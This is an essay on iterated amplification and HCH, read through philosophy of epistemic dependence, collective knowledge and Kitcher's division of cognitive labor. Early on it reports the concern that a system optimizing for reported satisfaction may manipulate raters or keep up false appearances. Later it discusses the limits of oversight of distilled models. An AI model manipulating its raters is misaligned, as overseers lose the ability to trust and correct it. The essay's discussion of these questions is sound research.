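# Division of cognitive labor and epistemic dependence as models for iterated amplification

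## Iterated amplification and two ideas from epistemology

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions so hard that no single person could answer them, or even judge an answer. A person splits the question into smaller ones, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person combines the answers. The assistant then learns to give the combined answer by itself, so it can help more with harder questions in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

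Christiano and colleagues started with the training signal, the feedback a learning system gets on how well it is doing. In Go, the result of the game provides this signal. For labelling pictures, people provide it. But no one person can weigh everything that makes one design for a city's transit system better than another, and evidence about long-term results arrives perhaps ten years late. Developers can instead use a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues consider this dangerous as well as inconvenient, because a system that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings.

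Scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. A large research project answers a question that none of its members could answer alone, and its leader signs off on work that she could not have done and cannot fully check. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone knows a result that no member of the team understands in full, and the same question arises for a person who relies on many machine-made answers. It is also unclear how far the comparison holds, since copies of one assistant differ from colleagues in ways that sometimes help and sometimes don't.

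### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H, the assistant X, and the two working together Amplify^H(X). Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

1. The system draws a question Q from a pool of practice questions. H asks a first subquestion Q₁ and X answers it with A₁. H reads the answer, asks Q₂, and carries on up to a fixed number k of subquestions. H then writes a final answer A. The system stores the whole exchange.
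2. A second model, H′, studies the stored exchanges and learns to predict what H does: which subquestion H asks next, and which final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions from the pool. The system keeps only the pairs of question and final answer.
4. X learns from those pairs to predict the final answer from the question alone.

H′ is meant to save the person's time. It only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. It also has to keep learning, because X's subanswers change as X improves.

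In the last process, distillation, the assistant X learns to give directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together. An answer that took k calls to X now takes one. X doesn't retain the exchange that produced the answer, and may reach the same answers in a quite different way, including by rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving an interesting problem piece by piece can be very inefficient.

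At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to easy subquestions to manage slightly harder questions, and X learns those too. At every point H and X together are a little better than X alone, so the answers X learns from keep improving as X does. The practice questions have to include the subquestions H will ask as well as the questions people care about, or X will never become a useful helper.

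Self-play training in Go has a similar structure, with search in the role of H, but the rules of Go determine who won. Iterated amplification has no external standard of this kind. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the replies. Christiano and colleagues keep a person involved in training so that X will learn this standard as it learns to answer questions.

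### Powers of a permutation

A permutation is a rule that shuffles a set of items. Write σ(x) for the item to which the rule sends x, and σⁿ(x) for the result of applying the rule n times. The question is always "what is σⁿ(x)?", for some n below 64. H can look up a single application of the rule. For anything more, H relies on two identities:

σ²ⁿ(x) = σⁿ(σⁿ(x))

σ²ⁿ⁺¹(x) = σ(σⁿ(σⁿ(x)))

Suppose there are eight items and the rule σ sends 1→4→7→2→8→5→3→6→1. The question is σ⁶(1), the item six steps along the chain from 1. Half of six is three, so H asks X for σ³(1). A competent X answers 2. H then asks for σ³(2), X answers 3, and H reports 3, which is correct. That answer goes into X's training data, along with many others for other permutations. Once X handles sixth powers reliably, H can use them to get twelfth and thirteenth powers.

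Splitting alone saves no work here. If H splits σ⁶³(x) until only single applications remain, the question tree has 63 leaves, so it takes as many steps as following the chain one item at a time. Distillation reduces the work because once X can compute 31st powers, H needs only two calls to X and one look-up. Five rounds of doubling take X from single applications to the 63rd power, but mistakes at lower powers can carry over to higher ones, which becomes a serious problem in puzzles of a million steps.

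### What the 2018 experiments tested

Permutation powering was one of five toy tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tried the method. In the other four, X had to work out the value of a variable defined through other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and identify which tree in a forest contains a given point. In all five tasks, a hand-coded program played H instead of a person, using a fixed recipe to split each kind of question.

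The experiments compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the system trains on the correct answers. X learned all five tasks, even though it trained only on answers that H′ and X had put together, which could have become nonsense as training went on. At worst, it learned modestly more slowly than the supervised system, and it used about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers, while the program that played H had to answer only between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the task.

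That is decent evidence that the loop can be stable. But as Christiano and colleagues were careful to point out, the experiments don't show whether humans can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they would do it. All five tasks had answers that a computer could work out and check, whereas the method is meant for tasks where nobody can. X also learned by imitating answers, while for many important uses they expected to derive a reward from the combined answers and train X to maximize it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the idea as being in its very early stages. It says that for the idea to work, a person must be able to identify clear smaller parts of a given piece of a task, and to do the smallest pieces herself, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

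### HCH and factored cognition

The loop would approach an ideal called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", if every step worked perfectly. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect she consults a copy of herself, who may consult further copies, without limit. Nobody can build HCH, but it defines precisely what a person's considered judgment would be if she had unlimited help from people just like her. Any version that could be built replaces the perfect copies with a learned model or, in one variant, a market's forecast. That version can be no more capable than the model inside it, and whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgment is an open question.

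HCH works only if hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that workers who each see only their own small, self-contained question can together do the work of a mind that sees everything. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organization that set out to test the hypothesis, offers a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the tree contains 10,101 quarter-hours of thought two levels down, or about 2,500 hours. That is more than a working year, but no copy works for longer than 15 minutes. The dispute is over whether many short sessions can accomplish what one person could in a year. Someone who spends a year on a physics problem learns physics along the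 way, and none of the copies has time to do that.

Unlike HCH, a system trained by iterated amplification is a single model, X, which has no tree inside it and answers without consulting anyone. If all goes well, its answers approximate those an enormous team of copies of H would have given. A user who asks the finished X a question gets only the answer, and would have to run another round of amplification to get subanswers to inspect.

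AI companies now also sell systems in which a lead model delegates to other models while answering a user's request. These systems resemble question trees and can be mistaken for amplification. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one. A lead agent plans the research and sends out subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window (the text a model can consider at one time). The subagents report back, and the lead agent decides whether to send out more or write up the result. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents, the system beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. In one task, the multi-agent system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent did not. The system used about 15 times as many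 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thinks this explains most of the improvement. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

So delegation can help a great deal, at least where a task splits into many independent searches. But the improvement comes while the system is answering, and Anthropic improved the team mainly by rewriting its prompts. The account does not include distillation, the step that would make the next lead agent as good as this whole team.

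The trees are also shallow. According to *Multiagent orchestration*, Anthropic's current documentation for developers, a lead agent can have only one level of subagents below it. A developer can list the lead agent as one of its own possible subagents, so it can consult copies of itself, but those copies cannot consult anyone further. In Anthropic's programming tool, according to its *Create custom subagents*, subagents can call other subagents, by default down to three layers. The agents in the first system also share a file system and remember their earlier turns, which makes the system more like an office than like factored cognition.

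### Who uses the method now

The 2018 paper left tests on complex real-world tasks to future work. Some recent projects have adopted its vocabulary for work that differs somewhat from the original.

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, trains openly available language models using a method it calls Iterated Distillation and Amplification. In Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), amplification means letting the model spend more computation on a question, by reasoning at length, checking its answer or sampling several answers. Distillation then trains the model to give the better answer without the extra computation. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends this to a model with 671 billion parameters. By the company's own figures, this model's reasoning chains are 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, and its performance matches that of the newest version of R1. The loop is recognizably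 the one Christiano and colleagues described in 2018, but without the human overseer who split the questions and was supposed to supply the goal and the standard of a good answer. Deep Cogito presents it as an advantage that its method isn't limited by an overseer's intelligence.

The "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in *SAGE-32B* (2026) trains a model on about five million recorded task runs by a stronger teacher model and on the teacher's critiques of failed attempts. Iterated amplification, by contrast, was meant for cases where there is no better expert to learn from.

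*Recursive Language Models* (2025) resembles iterated amplification more closely, though it does not use the name. A root model handles its input through a programming environment and can call other models on parts of it. The researchers recorded a large model doing this, filtered the records, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them. They trained the small model mainly to manage the input and to tell when another call is worth making. In the 2018 terminology, this trains H′, the part that splits questions, and leaves X unchanged. None of these projects tests the original claim that a person can direct copies of an assistant toward answers she could not judge by herself.

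### Why copies might be easier to manage than people

Christiano and colleagues base that claim on an analogy between coordinating several copies of X and organizing a human team, and point out that organizations often do far better than individuals. They then give three reasons why copies should be easier to coordinate than people.

First, the collaboration only has to help, even if it is inefficient. A company would close if ten employees together produced only 10% more than one. But if ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, their combined answer is still a better target than X's own, and distillation can train a single model to approximate it without running all ten copies.

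This bar is much lower, but some tasks still fall short of it. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and that some customers spent months building elaborate teams before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. The lack of improvement is an objection to amplification, unlike the wasted tokens and time, because it leaves X with nothing to learn from. Anthropic compares the problem to the game of telephone, since information degrades each time one agent passes it to another. In its experience, splitting a task helps when the parts need little of each other's context.

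The second reason is that copies need not work at the same time. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is a serious obstacle for a human team with a deadline, but one copy of X can start when another has finished. The permutation example depends on this, since H cannot ask for σ³(2) before learning that σ³(1) is 2. However, the later copy still has to learn what the earlier one found out. In the permutation example, that is a single number. Anthropic advises against giving the planning, writing and testing of one piece of software to different agents because the later stages need so much of what was learned in the earlier ones.

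Finally, training gives every copy the sole aim of solving the problem it receives, so there are no incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences to manage. This is a claim about what training achieves, and experiments on permutations and graphs could not seriously test it. Even if it is true, cooperative workers can coordinate badly. An early version of Anthropic's research system told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage. Because the instruction was vague, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others did the same work on supply chains in 2025.

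### Research teams and question trees

With these differences in mind, the parts of a research team map onto the parts of a question tree roughly as follows.

| Research team | Question tree | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | Overseer | The leader can talk to anyone on the team; the overseer has k questions |
| Plan of work | Decomposition | A team revises its plan over months |
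| Head of a subgroup | Copy that splits its subquestion further | Heads of subgroups differ in training; copies do not |
| Specialist at the bench | Leaf | The specialist knows things that the leader never learned |
| Report to the leader | Subanswer | Colleagues can go back and ask what a report meant |
| Student who learns to do alone what once took a team | Distillation | The student can usually explain the steps |

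The row about specialists matters most for the philosophy. A laboratory leader relies on a specialist because of what the specialist has learned, but a worker at a leaf in HCH has no expertise that the overseer lacks. The overseer relies on the worker only because the worker has had time to look into the question.

The division of cognitive labor is the way a research community spreads its members over different methods, theories or tasks. Philip Kitcher, the philosopher who modeled it, asked how a community should divide itself between rival methods and found that private ambition can help it do so well. A question tree divides work into different tasks, but it doesn't necessarily spread workers over rival methods. Identical copies given the same question will tend to approach it in the same way, so the overseer has to think of the less promising method and ask for it if any copy is to try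 it. Christiano and colleagues list the absence of competing motives as an advantage, but it may have a drawback here.

Epistemic dependence is John Hardwig's name for believing something because one has good reason to think that another person has good reasons for it, without having those reasons oneself. His standard case is a physics paper with 99 authors. The 2018 experiments contain a much smaller case. To find the distance from x to y in a network, the program that plays H asks X for the first point on the path, z. It looks up whether z is next to x, and gives up on the question if it is not. Otherwise it asks X for the distance from z to y, adds one, and reports the sum. It has checked only the first link and relies on X for the rest of the path. The researchers could compare the sum with the true distance. Nobody could do so on the tasks for which they designed the method, and H's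 grounds for believing the number would have to come from what H knows about X and how X learned.

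## Who knows the result of a paper with 99 authors?

In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a short article by 99 physicists, "Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV". They measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces particles that contain a charm quark. Hardwig (1985) used the article in *Epistemic Dependence* to ask whether any of the 99 knew the result and, if not, who did.

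William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee and one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Making the equipment and improving the Stanford Linear Accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, by sending the beam into a chamber of liquid hydrogen and photographing the particle tracks. The team split into five geographical groups to analyse the photographs. They looked at more than two million, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 charm events, of which 37 passed every check for the final calculation. The West Coast group, which handled about a third of the data, spent 60 person-years on its share. If the others worked at the same rate, the analysis took 180 person-years and the whole experiment 280.

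According to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Even a physicist who lived long enough to do it alone would have had no reason to try, since Bugg expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. The authors were all experimentalists, so none of them could make the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimentalists could have built the equipment. Many of the authors could not say how a given number in the article was reached. The people who drafted the article did not understand all of it either, and the team then met to argue over the draft.

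Hardwig calls the case extreme, though not very extreme for particle physics. Of the 42 articles on particles and fields that the journal published over three months of 1983, five had a single author and five had more than 40.

### Good reasons that are not evidence

Suppose A has evidence for some claim p and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig thinks this can make B's belief in p rational even if B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge the quality of A's evidence and would not understand it. He argues that it would be absurd to call such second-hand belief irrational, because people would then become less rational as their culture learned more and each person could check a smaller share of what it knew.

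Hardwig finds B's reasons odd because they are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for p. When a reader learns that the team has evidence for the cross section, the case for it does not get stronger. If each person in a chain relies on the next, the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth about particles by finding out what other people believe about them.

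Many people would dispute the claim about evidence. Learning that careful physicists have measured a result makes that result more probable, and on a common understanding of the word, anything that does that is evidence. Hardwig anticipates this objection and replies that the dispute is about what "evidence" means, and that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's. That claim is hard to deny, and it applies directly to a question tree. The support for an answer has to come from what someone found at the leaves and from the inferences that workers made on the way up, not from relaying the answer through ten levels.

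B can also check on A by asking C, another expert. But then B relies on C's judgment of A, which makes the chain longer and leaves B as dependent as before. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson should usually defer, but he allows an exception when there is evidence that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such evidence matters more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself.

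Hardwig ended "Epistemic Dependence" by suggesting that even rationality rests on trust to a disturbing extent, and in 1991 he wrote a paper on trust in the character of one's collaborators. Amplification has to rely on training where physicists rely on their collaborators' good character. Christiano and colleagues expected training to give every copy of the assistant the sole aim of solving its problem. An overseer who cannot test a subanswer, like a layperson relying on an expert, has to ask what produced it and whether training rewarded something other than correctness.

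How much the human depends on the copies varies with the version of the method. In HCH, she lacks only the time to do their work herself, and she could understand any one report. Hardwig's other conditions apply when she works with a trained assistant that has become more capable than she is, because she may then be unable to judge or even understand its answer to a subquestion.

### Persons A to E as a question tree

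Hardwig reduces collaborative research to a schema of five people and four claims:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

He adds that there is no other way to know p, and that everyone who relies on m, n or o does so only by knowing that someone else knows it. In the charm experiment, for example, m could be that a certain camera can pick out very short tracks, n how many photons went through the chamber, and o that the events on the team's list are charm decays. D can calculate the cross section, p, from n and o. E reads the article.

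As a question tree, with D as the overseer and E as the user, the schema looks like this:

```
E  user        accepts p from D
|
D  overseer    "Is p true?"   adds: if n and o, then p
|
+-- B  leaf    "Is n true?"   has the evidence for n
|
+-- C          "Is o true?"   adds: if m, then o
    |
    +-- A  leaf   "Is m true?"   has the evidence for m
```

D is more than a layperson here because she supplies the step from n and o to p, while E supplies only trust. An overseer has to be able to do at least what D does. In the schema, D also knows that C knows o. A bare question tree would pass o up to her without the grounds for trusting it, which have to come from somewhere else.

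Hardwig thinks we have to say that p is known, because otherwise most science and scholarship would not be knowledge, though he grants that a sufficiently courageous philosopher could accept that. If p is known, either D and E know it vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without understanding it, or a group knows it. In the second case, D should say "we know that p" and not "I know that p". This keeps the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it, but the knower is now a group rather than a person. Hardwig suggests that this may be easier to accept, but leaves the choice to the reader.

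We may not have to choose. *Group Agency and Epistemic Dependency* (2012) applies a model of group agents from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and concludes that we can say a group believes something without denying that individuals believe it too. A person can depend on a group as she would on an expert. On this view, the team knows the cross section, and E knows it because the team does. This seems right but incomplete, because we still need to know what a group must be like to know anything.

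### Knowledge without a knower

Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, turned Hardwig's dilemma into a set of claims that cannot all be true. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. People can come to know p from a group's report.
2. If they do, whoever made the report must know p, and not just from someone else's report.
3. Knowing p in that way requires being able to state the grounds for it.
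4. Nobody can state the grounds for p.

We have to give up claim 2 if we accept vicarious knowledge. If we say that the community knows the result, we have to give up claim 4, because the community can state the grounds even though no member can.

Claim 2 already faced apparent counterexamples. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, imagined a creationist teacher who teaches evolution because the curriculum requires it. Her pupils come to know things that she does not know, since she does not believe them. Biologists further back in the chain may know these things, so Peter Graham, another philosopher, devised a case in which nobody already believes what is taught. His creationist teacher finds a fossil on a school trip, correctly works out what evolutionary theory implies about it, and tells the pupils. Nobody has ever believed this conclusion before, yet the pupils seem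 to learn it. Faulkner repairs the claim by requiring that either someone in the chain or the chain as a whole has the knowledge. The teacher knows what the fossil looks like and what the theory implies about such fossils, and he combines the two correctly. An AI assistant that combines subanswers correctly could be in the same position, whether or not it believes anything.

Lackey thinks we can explain how people learn from a group's statement without assuming that the group knows anything. On her view, a hearer can know what she is told if the statement is reliable and true, and if she understands it, has some positive reason to accept it and has no unanswered reason to doubt it. When one person writes a report for the 47 members of the UN Population Commission, readers need the report to be reliable, but the commission doesn't have to know what is in it.

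Alexander Bird takes the opposite view. He holds that people whose jobs depend on one another form a group that can know something as long as the information is available, even if it is in no one's head. In his example, Dr N publishes a discovery that everyone ignores. After Dr N and the reviewers die, no living person believes the result. Bird says that science still knows it, because the article is there to read.

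Faulkner agrees that something has survived, but he can't see who the knower would be if no member of the community believes the result. He therefore gives up claim 3 and allows collective knowledge without a knower, provided that the right kind of grounds support the result and the community has access to them. In Dr N's case, the community has access because the article is in the library and some living scientists would understand it.

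Faulkner's account fits the charm experiment well, although many people will object that if nobody knows something, it isn't knowledge. No author could state all the grounds for the cross section, but the builders, the five groups and the people who did the calculation could each have supplied their part. The account is also the most useful one for thinking about machines, because we can ask where the grounds are and who has access to them without first settling whether a language model has beliefs.

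In *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, Pritchard (2022) is more skeptical that groups themselves can know things. He distinguishes three tiers of social knowledge in science. With socially facilitated knowledge, a person does the thinking and other people help, much as an instrument would. With socially extended knowledge, other people's information-processing becomes part of her own thinking, but the knowledge is still hers. Distributed knowledge is the only kind where the success belongs to the team and not to any member. Pritchard does not rule it out, but he thinks anyone who claims to have found it must show that neither of the other two kinds explains the case.

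The charm experiment meets that challenge better than most research would. Many of its authors could not say where the numbers came from, so it is hard to credit the measurement to one physicist's ability, however much help she had. But Pritchard accepts that people can know things mostly on an expert's word, as long as their own judgment about whom to trust plays a significant part. So E, as an individual reader, can know the cross section in this facilitated way, and her knowing it does not by itself prove that the team is a knower.

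Pritchard takes his conditions for extended knowledge from Andy Clark's discussion of Otto, a man with dementia who uses a notebook as his memory. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and accepts what it says more or less automatically. An overseer with many copies of an assistant could easily meet the first two conditions. But if she accepted the copies' subanswers as automatically as her own memories, she would no longer be overseeing them.

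### Eddington's photographic plates

In November 1919 Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity, and the *New York Times* reported it as a triumph. John Earman and Clark Glymour later argued that Eddington had discarded 18 photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the full data would have supported Newton. Miller builds his argument in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community* on this episode. He notes that the historian Daniel Kennefick has defended excluding the plates, but his argument does not depend on the accusation being true.

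Miller imagines two ordinary newspaper readers. Hyde lives in the world as Earman and Glymour describe it. Jekyll lives in a world where the expeditions did everything properly and the data did support Einstein. Both read the same headline and form the same true belief for the same reasons. Miller says Jekyll knows that the theory is correct and Hyde does not. Nothing about the two readers explains the difference, so it must lie in the evidence other people have. Jekyll's belief is supported well enough to be knowledge only because of evidence that his community has, possibly without any individual member having it.

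Miller has good answers to the objection that readers gather evidence of their own over time, as reports get confirmed and experts build up track records. Everyone can see, for instance, whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly. But confirmations often go back to the same source, and researchers rarely repeat very large experiments and computer proofs. Thousands of economists cited a study of public debt before a graduate student found major errors in its calculations. As for track records, Eddington's excellent reputation allowed him to make an unsupported claim without challenge.

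The weaker part of the argument is the claim that Jekyll knows. Miller stipulates that in such cases the scientists have good evidence but would have announced the same result without it. If Jekyll's Eddington would have declared victory whatever the plates showed, it seems that neither reader knows. Miller replies that we would then have to give up much of what we take ourselves to know, because such scientists are common. He cites an anonymous survey of about 3,200 scientists in which 0.3% admitted falsifying data, but 15.5% admitted dropping observations on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate. Giving up that much would be hard to accept, but that doesn't show that Jekyll knows. Either way, whether the readers know depends on what happened during the expeditions, which they can't find out from the newspaper.

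### What distillation does to the team

While a question tree is running, most of these accounts can find a place for knowledge in it. In HCH, A, B, C and D would all be there, each with their own part of the grounds, and together they would resemble the physicists. Training by iterated amplification never assembles that team. It performs one step of decomposition at a time, and then the assistant X learns from the result. Applied to Hardwig's schema, it would go roughly like this:

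1. The person H works out m from direct evidence. X learns to answer "Is m true?"
2. H asks X about m, gets the answer yes, and infers o. X learns to answer "Is o true?" from the question and the final answer alone.
3. H asks X about n, which it has learned in the same way, and about o. H infers p, and X learns to answer "Is p true?"
4. E asks X whether p is true, and X says yes.

D does her part in the third step, after A and C have left, so she cannot know that C knows o. She has an assistant, X, that learned from C's conclusions. Even this overstates C's role, because X learns from a large pool of practice questions and then answers new ones. Perhaps nobody ever split the question that E asks, in which case no A ever had the evidence for m.

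When X gives E the answer, the community of A, B, C, D and E does not have the evidence, because that community never existed. Bird's group needs people with interacting jobs and a body of available information, and the finished assistant provides neither. If Hardwig is right that a chain of vicarious knowledge must end in someone who has the evidence, E doesn't have vicarious knowledge either, because D was E's link to that person.

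X itself might be that someone. If it reaches p by working through the grounds for m, n and o, it has learned to do a team's work alone, and the chain ends with X. But a distilled model may rely on rules of thumb instead. The answer could then be right even though neither X nor anyone else has the grounds that the tree would have produced.

Faulkner's account seems more promising because it doesn't require a knower, but it does require access to the grounds, and X leaves behind nothing like Dr N's article. A user could rebuild the tree level by level with another round of amplification, but being able to produce grounds is not the same as having access to them. If it were, every theorem mathematicians could prove would already be collective knowledge.

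A rebuilt tree would also support p without supporting X's original answer. Faulkner discusses an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet that shows the difference. A husband has ample evidence that his wife is having an affair, but he bases his belief on the word of a notoriously untrustworthy gossip instead. Similarly, a rebuilt tree that someone has kept gives people good grounds for p, but X's original answer may not have rested on any such grounds.

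Developers could store every exchange from training. This would help somewhat, because an investigator could see how H had split similar questions and which subanswers H had accepted. But the archive would record training examples, whereas a scientific paper reports the work behind a particular result. The archive would not contain an exchange for a question that nobody had split, and it would not show which of millions of examples had shaped the answer E received.

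Human scientists also lose the grounds for their results. Researchers die, laboratories throw away raw data, and physicists rely every day on results whose origins they could not trace. But scientists publish, cite and archive partly to limit this loss. In iterated amplification the loss is by design, because distillation is meant to make the team unnecessary.

### Whether a dependable process is enough

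For a reliabilist, a true belief is knowledge if a dependable process produced it, so no one needs to hold the evidence. If X nearly always gives the correct 63rd power of a permutation, it is natural to say that a user who asks X for one knows the answer, just as she would if she used a calculator. The same follows from Lackey's conditions, provided the user has some reason to trust X.

Miller argues that reliabilists cannot escape his problem so easily, and we can adapt it to AI. Suppose two assistants give E the same true answer. One learned from sound combined answers. The other learned a faulty rule that happens to work for this question, because H kept accepting a bad subanswer during its training. E cannot tell the assistants apart, and her reading and reasoning are equally dependable in both cases. A reliabilist who looks only at what goes on inside E therefore has to treat the two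 cases alike.

A reliabilist can solve this problem by considering more of the process behind the belief. Sanford Goldberg, whose work Miller extends, holds that this process can run through other people's minds, including those of people far away in time and space. Training would then be an early part of the process that ends in E's belief. The first assistant's training tends to produce true answers to questions of this kind and the second's does not, so E knows the answer only in the first case. Reliabilism can therefore count a distilled answer as known more easily than any of the other accounts can, even though the team that would have justified it never existed.

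Faulkner would object that some claims need a particular kind of support, however reliable the source. He thinks no one can know the charm cross section unless someone has done the experiment. If an assistant had given the physicists the right figure before they took any pictures, they might have been impressed, but they would still have wanted to take the pictures. The objection is much weaker for powers of a permutation, where a reliable calculation seems to be enough. Unfortunately, the questions that motivated iterated amplification, such as which transit system would serve a city best, are more like the physics question.

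Pritchard argues that someone with a brain lesion that happened to produce true beliefs reliably would not have knowledge, because her success would not be due to her cognitive abilities. X's reliability is not accidental like the lesion's, since people trained X to get answers right, but on Pritchard's view E still has to contribute something. An astronomer who uses the Hubble telescope knows how to operate it and interpret the data. E would need a comparable sense of which questions X handles well and when to suspect its answers. If she accepts whatever X tells her, she is gullible, and Pritchard denies that gullibility can give her knowledge.

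She can get part of that sense by testing X on questions with known answers. For questions nobody can check, she has to assume that X's success carries over, which depends on whether H split the harder questions well and whether X learned the right lesson from the results. A strict reliabilist will say that E can know p even if nobody can show that the process is dependable. That may be true, but it doesn't much help a city council decide whether to build the transit system. If the council asked for one more round of amplification, it would have a D who can explain how n and o lead to p but has to rely on X for n and o.

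## Two methods for one molecule and how researchers divide between them

The 99 physicists who measured the charm cross section worked together on one experiment. A research community usually has several methods to choose from, and its members divide among them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether scientists who each choose sensibly for themselves will divide in a way that is sensible for the community. He concluded that they often won't, and that scientists with less noble motives may do better.

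His example, based on the real case of DNA, is a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, taking photographs to rule out ways in which the atoms might be bonded, or they can guess and build models from something like a child's construction set. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography. The chemists are thoroughly rational, so they all use it. But only model-building could have revealed this molecule's structure, so they still haven't found it.

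Kitcher thinks stubborn people have sometimes saved real communities from this fate. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Du Toit may have been unreasonable given the evidence of the time, but geology was better off with him than if everyone had given up. Kitcher says much the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had dropped it. Priestley was wrong, but he did chemistry no harm by giving the old theory every last chance.

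A scientist can believe one theory and work on another, but Kitcher finds that this only moves the problem from whether her beliefs are reasonable to whether her choice of work is. A chemist whose sole aim is to find the truth herself has no reason to work on the option she thinks is worse. Doing so becomes reasonable once she cares whether the community finds the truth, no matter which member finds it. Kitcher thinks this altruistic ideal is rather different from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality.

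### The best split

Suppose there are N chemists, of whom n use crystallography and the other N − n build models. A return function gives the chance that a method will deliver the answer when a given number of people use it. Kitcher requires it to be zero when nobody uses the method, to rise as more people join, and to level off at some ceiling, which represents the method's prospects if labor were unlimited. The simplest function he considers is

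pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the ceiling for method i and k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra workers. The first few people make the most difference, and each later one adds less.

Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which keeps the algebra short, and that everyone can recognize a right answer when a method delivers it. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances:

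p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

This is largest when one more chemist would add as much to either method, which happens when p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n)). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, and ceilings of 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, the formula gives 52.6 crystallographers. The best split is therefore 53 crystallographers and 47 model-builders, who together have a 0.795 chance of finding the structure. If all 100 use crystallography, the chance is 0.500. The hundredth crystallographer adds about two in a million to the community's chance, whereas the first model-builder would add almost three in a hundred.

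Dividing is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN, which happens when there are many workers, the methods respond quickly to effort, or one method isn't much better than the other. With these numbers, everyone should work on crystallography only if the community has about six chemists or fewer.

### What a prize does

Kitcher then imagines a neighboring country where the chemists are ruthless egoists. They don't care about the truth, but they want the prize that goes to whoever finds the structure. If a method succeeds, each person using it has the same chance of winning. A chemist choosing a method therefore has to consider how many others are using it as well as how likely it is to succeed.

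If all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who defects to model-building has a chance of almost 2.9%, so somebody defects, and others follow. This continues until nobody can gain by switching, which happens near

n = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

For these numbers that is 62.5, and the chemists settle at 63 to 37.

| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Chance of success |
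|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Everyone wants the prize | 63 | 37 | 0.792 |
| Best possible split | 53 | 47 | 0.795 |

The egoists don't quite reach the best split of 53 to 47. At that split, a crystallographer has a 0.94% chance of the prize and a model-builder only 0.63%, so some model-builders switch to crystallography. This hardly hurts the community, since both methods already have nearly all the people they can use.

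The egoists' split is further from the best one when the methods respond slowly. If k is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the best split gives a 0.515 chance of success. The egoists settle at 81 to 19, not near the formula's 62.5, because the formula holds only when k is fairly large. Their chance of success is 0.496, still well above the 0.432 that the truth-seekers get by all choosing crystallography.

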